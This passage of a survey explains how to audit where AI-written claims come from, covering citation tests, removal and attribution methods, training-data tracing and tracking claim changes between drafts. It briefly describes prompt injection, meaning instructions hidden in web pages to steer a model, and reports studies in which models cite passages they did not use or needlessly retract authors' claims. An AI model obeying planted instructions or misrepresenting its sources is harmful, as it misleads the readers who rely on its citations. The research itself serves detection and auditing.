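The agents Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from the original model by −1.6 to +4.3 percentage points on the four datasets, and none of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search was slightly worse on all four, and its increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth was significant. That increase wasn't significant when the researchers planted the words in a random passage or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so it is weak evidence that the training did harm.

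The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The result is unsurprising because the rewards depend on the answer and, for R-Search, on steps in the search, but never on the citations. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, and here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer about half the questions on one dataset. Its citations might be better or worse when it runs its own searches.

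### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan concede that the planting test can be read another way. Once the researchers add the words, the passage does contain them, and a model told to answer "using ONLY the numbered passages" might reasonably cite any passage that contains the words of its answer. Checking some of the moved citations by hand would show how often this reading fits, but they haven't done so.

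This objection is stronger for some planted phrases than for others. A cartoon summary that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't establish who played the Joker in a particular film, so it doesn't support the claim. But a four-word phrase such as "Paris hosted in 1924" can state a whole fact, and a passage that ends with it arguably does support the claim. The model also ignored the planted words in at least 85% of cases, so it can't have been citing every passage that contained them.

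The planting test has a more basic problem as a measure of use. The model may have read "Heath Ledger" in the passage about Ledger, then separately looked for a passage to cite and picked the wrong one. The answer would then depend on a retrieved source other than the one it cited. The test is good evidence that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from a passage or from parametric memory.

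### Changing a fact in the source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from its memory. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and on memory if it repeated the original.

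For example, they asked who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit* and changed the year in the passages to 1952. The model still dated the film to 1977, and cited three passages for the sentence. They also changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That date is absurd, but the citation is faithful because it points to the source the model used.

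| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |

The four largest models cited a source for between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for their other claims. A reader therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from memory.

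These rates depend heavily on how the passage was edited. The 7-billion-parameter model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the false year was two to five years from the true one, and for 16.3% when it was more than a century away. A model might well use a passage and still reject an impossible date, so small edits are a better measure of reliance on memory. Abbas and colleagues also found that the first version of their test changed the number in each passage's text but not in its title. A model could read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to have remembered it. Fixing this cut the measured rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

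In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model gave the false number but also mentioned the true one and objected that the source seemed wrong. The test wasn't designed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues count them as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

When a model repeats a false number inserted into the passages, it shows that the passages can override the model's memory, but not that they determined its original answer. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the tested numbers without any passages, and it followed the edited passages for 191 of these. Either source could have supplied these numbers in the original run, so the test can't show which one the model used. The test also covers only claims with a number to edit, and the models are much smaller than those behind current commercial products.

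Abbas and colleagues also tested four models that check entailment, and none could reliably identify which claims came from memory. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This can't explain their result, because they had replaced the number in every passage, so the cited text contradicted the claim. The checkers did not detect that the years differed. The argument does hold when the source and the model's memory agree, as in the example about Germany's capital.

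### Removing one document at a time

*Leave-one-out* testing is the simplest way to measure the effect of a whole document. A program removes one document from the input, runs the model again and compares the results. Faizan and Alharthi define the influence of a document *r* in ProvenAI as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the model's outputs with and without it:

influence(*r*) = Σ *p*(*y*) × log( *p*(*y*) / *p*₋ᵣ(*y*) )

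Here *p*(*y*) is the probability of an output *y* when the model has all the documents, and *p*₋ᵣ(*y*) is its probability without document *r*. The sum runs over all possible outputs and is zero if removing *r* doesn't change their probabilities.

Suppose a model writes "4.2" with probability 0.9 and "4.1" with probability 0.1 when it has Example Corp's filing, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 when it doesn't. The influence of the filing is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The most likely answer is "4.2" in both cases, so someone who compared only the final texts would find no influence.

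ProvenAI has this weakness because the software that ran its model didn't provide probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi instead compare the texts:

estimated influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Each change is the share of words or citations that don't appear in both versions. This formula can also indicate influence where there is none. If "Revenue was $4.2 billion" becomes "The company reported revenue of $4.2 billion", the claim hasn't changed, but only three of the eight distinct words appear in both sentences. The estimated influence is therefore 0.8 × 5/8, or 0.5, even if the citations stay the same. Comparing the extracted claims would be a better test for an audit.

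ProvenAI then labels a document influential if its score reaches the median for that question or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. About half the documents will therefore pass, whether the model relied on all of them or hardly any. In the example about two film-makers' nationality, eight of the ten passed, which is possible only if at least four had exactly the same score. ProvenAI called the cited document that fell below the cut-off a "hallucinated citation", although removing it changed most of the answer.

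The evidence on influence consists of examples like this one. Faizan and Alharthi ran ProvenAI on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test because it would have needed about 11 runs per question. The average influence of zero they report for that evaluation is therefore a placeholder.

Random variation is another problem for any test that compares newly generated answers. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) had GPT-5.4 write new final answers from the same saved searches. In 15% of cases, whether the model cited a particular document changed. An auditor who removed that document and reran the model once could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the removal. The auditor should therefore run the model several times both with and without the document.

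### Removing sources at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that removes many sources at once and doesn't need new answers. It works in four steps:

1. Software divides the input into sources, usually single sentences.
2. It creates a set of shortened inputs, keeping or dropping each source at random with equal probability.
3. For each shortened input, it calculates how likely the model would be to write the original statement.
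4. It fits a linear formula that predicts this likelihood from which sources were present. The weight of each source in the formula is its score.

The method converts probabilities to log-odds before fitting the formula, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. It also favours formulas in which most weights are zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sources. It therefore needs relatively few shortened inputs. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 were enough for 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98.

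Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring sources mattered by removing them and measuring how much less likely the statement became. With two small models on three datasets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and three other methods. One of those three, which adds up the model's attention to each source, did almost as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on the other.

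The method can understate a source's influence on claims that build on earlier ones, because it keeps the preceding part of the answer fixed while it scores a statement. When the model writes Example Corp's 19% margin, its answer already contains the net income and revenue, so it can calculate the margin without the filing. Removing the filing may then barely affect the margin, and the score would be low even though the figures originally came from the filing. The margin's record already links to those two claims, so an auditor can instead test whether the model used the filing for them.

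### When several passages contain the same fact

Removal tests work worst when sources repeat the same information. Suppose the model receives Example Corp's filing and its press release, and both give revenue of $4.2 billion. The model still writes the figure if either document is removed, but can't produce it if both are.

| Documents in the input | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Filing and press release | 1 |
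| Filing only | 1 |
| Press release only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Leave-one-out starts with both documents. Removing either the filing or the press release leaves the probability at 1, so each document scores zero, and the test wrongly suggests that the model used neither.

Random removal also tests the filing when the press release is absent. If the method drops each document half the time, the press release is present in half the cases, where the filing makes no difference, and absent in the other half, where the filing raises the probability from 0 to 1. The average effect is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1, or 0.5. By the same reasoning, the press release also gets 0.5. (ContextCite's own scores would differ because it uses log-odds.)

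This works less well as the number of copies grows, because a copy has an effect only when all the other copies are absent. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, solves this by adding the documents one at a time in every possible order and averaging each document's effect across those orders. In this example, the first copy added gets all the credit in each order, so each of the *n* copies gets an average of 1/*n*.

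| Documents that each contain the fact | Leave-one-out | Random removal at one half | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

With five copies, there is also about a 36% chance that 32 random removals never drop all five at once, and then every copy scores zero. Shapley values avoid this, but calculating them requires the result for every combination of documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to sets of six documents, which have 64 combinations.

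Web search results often repeat the same fact. Selvam and Ghosh ran 129 everyday questions through a search agent, and for 125 of them a single search returned at least two documents that a model judge found to support the same fact. They also showed that a citation doesn't reveal which of these documents produced the claim. When they rewrote one document of a pair with headings and lists, the model cited it 0.5 more times per answer than when they rewrote it as plain paragraphs. In one case, the model didn't cite a page about passport rules when it was in paragraphs, but cited it three or four times when it had headings. The model cited the competing page every time.

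The model's memory can act as another copy of the revenue figure. If the model can produce the figure without any documents, the figure's probability stays near 1 even when both documents are absent, and every method in the table scores them near zero. Those scores correctly show that the documents weren't necessary, but the model may still have taken the figure from them.

This may be why removal tests did badly when Abbas and colleagues checked them against the results of editing facts. For each method, they calculated the probability that it would rate a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages. Guessing scores 0.5. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, leave-one-out scored 0.54 and ContextCite 0.51. The comparison includes only 35 claims from memory. It is also somewhat unfair to the removal tests, because editing a fact shows which source the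 model follows when the passages and its memory conflict, while removal measures how much the passages contribute when the two agree.

An auditor can avoid part of the problem by finding every retrieved passage that contains the fact and removing them all together. If the model then stops making the claim, the claim depended on those passages as a group. If the model still makes the claim, it can do so from memory, and the auditor can't tell from this test whether the passages also contributed to the original output.

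### Reading the model's internals

Researchers with access to a model's weights can check whether it used a document without removing documents one by one. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called MIRAGE. It first calculates the model's probabilities for each token of the answer with and without the retrieved documents, and selects the tokens where the difference is large. For each selected token, it finds the token the model would most likely have produced without the documents. It then measures how much each word in the documents affects the choice between the two tokens, using *gradients*, which show how much a small change in an input would change the output. MIRAGE cites the document with the most influential words.

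Without the documents, the model might assign "3.9" a higher probability than "4.2" in the revenue claim. MIRAGE would then select the token "4.2" and, if it works as intended, trace it to the cell in the filing.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human labels for 1,144 pairs of answers and documents in five languages. The best version of MIRAGE agreed with the labels 87% of the time on average, compared with 84% for a much larger entailment model that needed machine translation. But the human labellers judged whether each document supported the answer, so high agreement shows that MIRAGE is good at finding supporting documents, not whether the model used them.

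In an example from Qi and colleagues, a document explained how to stop a siren by entering a code after accidentally setting off an alarm. The model wrote that entering the code can prevent false alarms, and cited the document. An entailment model accepted the citation, but MIRAGE found no source for the sentence. Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But the model probably got the idea of entering a code from that document and misread it. If so, a test of whether the model used the document should have identified it as a source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make the same point about misread sources in general.

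van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied how a model decides to add a citation at all. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other, a technique called *activation patching*. If copying a part made the model more or less likely to write an opening bracket instead of a full stop after its answer, that part affected the decision to cite.

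The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same thing, in this case Uganda. Many parts of the model contributed, and disrupting one of them could remove more than 60% of the tendency to cite. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

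The researchers could also change the citations while leaving the answers mostly alone. A 20% boost to the parts they had identified restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening a smaller set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with slightly more effect on the answers. This suggests that the model chooses its citations partly through a separate process, which would also explain why planting a few matching words can move a citation. Van Dort and Heuss caution that they can't say how much the two processes overlap, because they studied one model with single short documents and didn't trace how it produces its answers.

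Nobody has yet turned these findings into a reliable test for individual claims. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods. The best one measured how much the documents changed the model's probabilities at the disputed number, similar to the first stage of MIRAGE. It ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages 79% of the time. But even at its most favourable setting, more than half of the claims it flagged were false alarms, because claims from memory were so rare. It also mostly detected what the model could state without the documents, which doesn't show whether the model used them.

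These methods also require the model's weights or probabilities, which the companies behind the leading commercial models generally don't provide for this purpose. An outside auditor can still edit or remove documents and compare the model's repeated answers.

### When support is enough

Most readers of the note on Example Corp need to know only whether the cited filing supports the claim. If the filing gives revenue of $4,217 million, they can confirm the claim whether the model read the figure there or remembered it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it didn't produce the claim. This seems wrong for a source like a company filing, which is equally good evidence for its figures whether or not the model used it.

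Post-rationalisation can still mislead these readers if the model cites a source that agrees with its claim and ignores others that don't. Testing whether the model used the cited source wouldn't reveal this, but checking whether each passage in the retrieval log supports the claim would. If the log includes an amended filing with a different figure, the check would find the contradiction even though the model never cited that filing.

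Whether the model used the cited source matters when someone needs to explain or correct the system's behaviour. If a generated note gives the wrong revenue for a company, a developer needs to know whether the model misread the cited filing, took the number from an uncited page or reproduced an old figure from its training data. Checking whether the filing supports the claim can show only that the filing doesn't contain the number.

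Identifying the source that produced a claim also matters for detecting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker tries to manipulate the answer by hiding instructions in a web page that the model later reads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted such instructions in the input, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. A check of only the cited sources would miss the instructions if the model followed them without citing the page.

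An organisation may need to show that a ruling followed from the regulation it cites, or that a confidential file did not influence it. *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes that a compliance ruling can validly cite a paragraph only if removing that paragraph would change the ruling. This rule is too strict when two paragraphs each justify the ruling on their own, because removing either one changes nothing and both citations fail. Removing both together would be a fairer test.

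Payments to publishers could depend on how well a source supports the answer or on its causal effect on the answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes dividing credit among overlapping sources in AI search according to how well each supports the answer. This rewards useful pages even if the model read the fact elsewhere. Paying by causal effect would require the tests above to work much better than they do now.

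When an organisation does test for use, its record should store the test and the result instead of a yes or no. For the revenue claim, an entry might read, "Removing the filing lowered the probability of the claim from 0.90 to 0.88. Removing both the filing and the press release lowered it from 0.90 to 0.15." An auditor could then see that the claim depended on the two documents together, and that the test didn't establish which one the model relied on.

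## Tracing claims that come from training data

If the revenue claim came from the model's parametric memory, it has no retrieval record. Any citation attached to it was chosen to fit the claim and doesn't show where the model got the figure.

Researchers have tried to trace claims to their sources in the training data by searching the data for the words of the model's answer, estimating which documents changed the model, and ranking candidate documents by how likely each is to be the source.

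### Matching the words of an answer

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the complete training data of OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. For one of these models, the data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. It finds every run of words in the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A run can't cross a sentence boundary, and a run inside a longer match doesn't count.
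2. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps about one run for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and also extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores word overlap and gives rare words more weight.

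The developers prepared a *suffix array* for the first step because reading through the training data each time would be far too slow. The array lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match that starts at a given word, the tool looks up where the answer's text from that word onward would fall in the list. Texts with the same opening words are next to each other, so the longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries. In a test on 98 answers with an average of 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer. The server needed 40 terabytes of disk space but no graphics processors.

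A match can easily be irrelevant to the claim. If the claim is that Example Corp's "fourth-quarter revenue was $4.2 billion", the text might match an article about another company but not Example Corp's own filing, where the table reads "4,217". A model judge rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant to the conversation, but a relevant document may not state the claim. Matching can also miss a source when the output rewords it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did well on seven-token pieces of code but often failed to rank the true source first for longer pieces with renamed variables, because each new name interrupted the match.

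Even a relevant match doesn't show that the document influenced the model, which may have learned the same fact from documents with different wording. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on web text in which they had planted copies of maths problems. A method that compares texts found the planted copy for 90% of the problems the model had memorised and 94% of those it hadn't, so finding the copy was no evidence that the model had learned from it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes the reverse case, in which models complete a text word for word although, by definitions based on shared runs of tokens, it wasn't in their training data.

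### Estimating which documents changed the model

The most direct test would be to remove a document from the training data, train the model again and see whether it still makes the claim. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the model that already exists. For a training document *d* and a claim *c*, the formula is

influence(*d*, *c*) = *g*(*c*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

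Here *g* is the gradient of the model's *loss* on a text, and the loss is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability. The gradient has one number for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. A positive score means the claim would probably become less likely if the model were trained without the document.

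Suppose a model had only two weights, with curvatures of 1 and 2, and the revenue claim's gradient was (2, 1). A news report with gradient (3, 2) would score 2 × 3 ÷ 1 + 1 × 2 ÷ 2 = 7. A recipe with gradient (−1, 2) would score −2 + 1 = −1, so removing it should make the claim slightly more likely.

The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, but language model training rarely does. It also requires a lot of computation and storage, since each gradient for a model with 8 billion weights contains 8 billion numbers. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers and still needed 87 terabytes for 365 million passages. Storing one gradient of that size for each document in OLMo's training data would take about 750 terabytes. Faster software helps with the calculations.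 *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors, but each test covered only 512 short training texts.

Researchers can check the estimates on small models by retraining them many times on random subsets of the data. They add up the scores of the documents in each subset and measure how well these totals predict the retrained models' behaviour. The resulting correlation, called the *linear datamodeling score*, is 1 if the totals put the retrained models in the right order and 0 if there is no relationship. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bergson* with 400 retrained versions of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

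| Method | What it needs besides the training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A record of the whole training process | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several saved versions of the model from during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Final weights | 0.18 |

A developer can therefore get accurate estimates by planning for them before training. These results are for *fine-tuning*, a short extra round of training on a small dataset. For the main stage of training, in which a model learns most of its facts, Dagli and colleagues compared seven methods, not including MAGIC, on models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The best method scored only 0.16 to 0.18, while simple word overlap scored about 0.09.

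Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, couldn't retrain their 8-billion-parameter model, so they trained the finished model for one more step on a passage and measured how much more likely the correct answer became. The passages that TrackStar chose raised the correct answer's probability by 2.11% on average, compared with 0.83% for passages chosen by BM25. But BM25's top ten passages included at least one that stated the fact in 85% of cases, compared with 52% for TrackStar. The single-step check probably favours TrackStar, because both depend on gradients in the finished model. It also doesn't show whether the passage mattered when the model first learned the fact.

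The passages TrackStar ranks highly can still be informative when they don't support the claim. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and the top-ranked passage was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from the name, in which case the claim is correct but no source states it.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether influence functions find the sources of facts. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that linked the two parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They also removed most sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. For the 261 facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly.

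At most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both parts of the fact, or 35% in a second collection of text where only 52 facts qualified. These rates are far better than chance, but most of the top sentences would be misleading as citations. With one method on Wikipedia, 66% named only one part, such as a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France.

Some of these sentences may have influenced the model. The first model knew roughly 660 of the facts that Wikipedia covered well, so the second still got about 400 of them right without the removed sentences. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the test was multiple choice, which makes guessing easier. But the estimates are also unreliable. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which they only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

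### Ranking candidate documents

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, set the more modest goal of giving an auditor a short list of documents that might be the source. To test this, they needed facts with a known origin, so they created FakeWiki, a collection of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. They trained nine open models further on the articles, then asked the models questions about them.

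Each article has several variants. Some paraphrase it and others embed the same facts in an article on an unrelated topic, and both count as correct sources. The *anti-documents* keep the topic and most of the wording but leave out or change the facts needed to answer the questions, so a method that looks only for similar text will tend to rank them highly.

Li and colleagues compared eleven kinds of text search with two methods of their own:

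- *SteerFuse* runs the model on each document and stores the average of its internal state. It compares this with a representation of the answer's words, then combines the result with a text search.
- *ScoringModel* is a small network that learns from pairs of answers and documents, with anti-documents among the wrong examples. Its inputs are the model's internal states, text representations or both. They trained it on 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest.

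The table gives the share of answers with at least one correct source among the top ten documents. The best text search is whichever did best for each model and question type.

| Type of question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Wrapped in a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
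| Surrounded by filler text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Rewritten indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

These averages probably overstate the benefit of the new methods. For five of the models, SteerFuse did almost exactly as well on plain questions as the text search it includes, but for the other four it did about twice as well. Yet Li and colleagues report that combining the two signals added only 2 points on average to the better one. This suggests that the text searches for those four models ran under different conditions. ScoringModel's largest gains on altered questions were also with those four models. For the other five, it beat the best text search by about 8 points on plain questions and 7 on altered ones.

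ScoringModel put a correct source first for only about 40% to 60% of plain questions, depending on the model, so an auditor would have to read several documents. The search would also be much harder in a real training set, which can contain billions of documents and has no list of known sources to train on. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Because they trained the models on several versions of each article, their test can't show which version the model learned the fact from.

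### What each method adds to the record

The entries below are invented examples for the revenue claim.

| Method | Who can run it | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Anyone with the full training data | "Revenue was $4.2 billion" appears in 31 documents, of which two are about Example Corp |
| Influence estimation | Anyone with the training data and the weights | A news report on the results scored highest, followed by a page about Example Corp's third quarter |
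| Ranking candidates | Anyone with candidate documents, for text search; SteerFuse and some versions of ScoringModel also need the weights | The press release ranked first of 5,000 documents and the filing second |

None of these entries is enough to fill in the source field. The document still needs a support check, and the record should mark it as a source found afterwards. The document may contain an error that its publisher has since corrected. The use field should remain "unknown" after text matching or ranking. After influence estimation, it could hold the score, the method and the method's measured accuracy, but the score would be weak evidence with current methods.

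Very few models allow all of this. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are the only ones with public data for every stage of training. Many other developers release the weights but not the data, which *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) attributes to concerns about copyright liability and competition. A developer could still run text matching on its private data and show users the results, but outsiders would have to trust that the search was complete.

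### What outsiders can establish about a closed model

For a closed model, whose weights and training data are private, an outsider can show that the model states the revenue figure with its search tools off, and can find a public document that supports the figure. Neither result identifies the document from which the model learned the figure.

*Membership inference* tests whether a text was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model finds it unusually predictable. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested this method under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated one stage of OLMo 2's training with some of the text replaced by chosen documents, then compared the result with the official model, which was otherwise trained on the same data. With thirteen pairs of similar documents, where one document in each pair was used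 in training, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. Results for single documents varied too much to be reliable.

An outsider has no such comparison model for a commercial system, and often can't see the probabilities that most of these tests require. Copies are another problem. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that a positive result based only on the model can't prove that a particular document was in the training data, because the model may have been trained on a near-copy. Example Corp's press release would probably appear on many news sites, so a positive result wouldn't identify which version was in the training data.

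A publisher can prepare better evidence in advance. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes planting natural-looking text that a model is likely to memorise, so that the text's owner can later test models for it. If a financial news site did this and a model reproduced the planted text, the site would have good evidence that the model had trained on its articles or on copies of them. But this wouldn't show that the model learned Example Corp's revenue from one of those articles.

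## Tracking how claims change between drafts

The last field in the record for Example Corp's revenue covers revisions: "Added in draft 1; no change since; not withdrawn." Software can easily find the words that differ between two saved drafts, but to fill in this field, a person or a model still has to work out which claims changed.

### Why a text comparison is not a claim history

Suppose an editor replaces "Q4 revenue was $4.2bn." with "Fourth-quarter revenue was $4.2 billion." Half of the characters in the new sentence are new, but the claim is the same. If the editor then deletes one word, "probably", from "Revenue probably rose because of the price increase.", a guess becomes a statement of fact.

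A common measure of text change ranks these two edits the wrong way round. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other:

preservation = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the original)

The minimum preservation score is 0. The first edit makes 20 changes to a 22-character sentence, so it scores 0.09. The second makes 9 changes to a 52-character sentence and scores 0.83.

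In *RARR*, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) used this measure to test an early system that researched and revised a language model's statements. The system writes questions about each part of a passage and searches the web for answers. If the evidence and the passage imply different answers, a model edits the passage. In one example, the model changes the time it takes for airflow to switch between the nostrils from 45 minutes to two hours, to match an article. The system rejects any edit that changes more than 50 characters or half the length of the text.

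RARR measures how much of the original text a revision keeps, because an editor could otherwise achieve perfect support by replacing the passage with a copy of the source. Character counts miss changes in meaning, so people also judged whether each revision preserved the original intent. RARR outputs the revised passage with up to five extracts of evidence, but no history of each claim. It does produce most of what a history needs, including the evidence that prompted each edit, and could easily store this.

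### Labelling what happened to each claim

A claim history takes four steps:

1. Extract the claims from both drafts, keeping hedges, dates and other qualifiers.
2. Match each old claim with the new claim about the same thing.
3. Label what happened to it.
4. Store both wordings, the reason for the change, the evidence, and who or what made it.

The matching step has to pair claims about the same subject, even if they contradict each other. If it pairs only claims with the same meaning, a sentence that denies an old claim won't match it, and the record will wrongly show the old claim as dropped.

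Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) define six labels in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*. The invented examples below start from the claim "The price increase raised fourth-quarter revenue."

| Label | Wording in the new draft |
|---|---|
| Kept | Fourth-quarter revenue rose because of the price increase |
| Strengthened | The price increase raised revenue all year |
| Weakened | The price increase may have raised fourth-quarter revenue |
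| Narrowed in scope | In the US, the price increase raised fourth-quarter revenue |
| Retracted | The results do not show that the price increase raised revenue |
| Dropped | No mention of the effect |

Their method is slightly simpler than the four steps. A model lists the claims in the original paragraph, then receives the original, the list and the rewrite, and labels each claim. This avoids matching two separately worded lists, but it misses claims that the rewrite adds. It also allows only one label per claim. If a claim becomes both broader and more tentative, the method records only that it was weakened. A full record should allow several labels.

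The entry for the weakened claim might read: "Draft 3; weakened; 'raised' became 'may have raised'; reason: reviewer's comment 4; evidence: page 12 of the filing, which also credits higher sales volumes; edited by the model and approved by the analyst." *Monitoring Auditable Claims in the Cloud* (2023) proposes storing revisions much as programmers store versions of code. A later revision can replace an earlier one or revoke its claims, but nobody can alter a saved revision, so a withdrawn claim would remain in the history.

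### How often models change an author's claims

Liao and colleagues took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They asked 12 models to revise each paragraph so that it would "hold up under peer review", giving them only the paragraph and a short description of where it appeared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then labelled what happened to the 482 claims. The table gives the results for seven models, with "softened" meaning weakened or narrowed.

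| Model | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 38% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17% | 1.0% |

The instruction affects how claims change as much as the model does. In a separate comparison of prompts, GPT-6-astra softened 9% of claims and retracted 0.2% when asked only for polishing. When asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, the model softened 33% and retracted 9.5%. When asked for scientific accuracy, with no mention of review, it softened 31% and retracted 6.6%. A revision record should therefore include the instruction used to produce each draft.

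Claims change more under repeated revision. In another test, each model went through three rounds of reviewing the paragraph as a peer reviewer would and revising it to address its own review. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted 11% to 25% of the claims, compared with 1.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. By the third round, 24% to 30% of the original claims were missing, depending on the model.

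Liao and colleagues read 12 of the dropped claims. The model had replaced about a third of them with disclaimers, such as a statement that the evidence doesn't establish the claim. About half had disappeared when the model rewrote the paragraph to be more precise, and one or two had only been reworded. An auditor who wants to know why a claim disappeared therefore has to read both drafts.

A retraction can also be an improvement. Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's treatment of 58 claims, 46 of which the tracker had marked as retracted, with the full papers. Both students considered 28 of the changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both found overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all four changes to claims that both found supported were unnecessary. The "retracted" label alone doesn't show whether a change was right, so the new claim must also be checked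 for support.

### Disagreement over "weakened" and "retracted"

The tracker labeled 46 of the 58 changes as retractions. The PhD students agreed on that label for only 18, and at least one of them chose it for 28, so the tracker's retraction rates are probably too high by human standards.

Other models' results differed from the tracker's in the opposite direction. Liao and colleagues had three coders relabel 762 claims, then compared the results with the original labels.

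| Coder | Same label | Kappa, all six labels | Kappa, retracted or not | Retractions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, second run | 87% | 0.72 | 0.87 | 12 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 0.49 | 0.35 | 17 |

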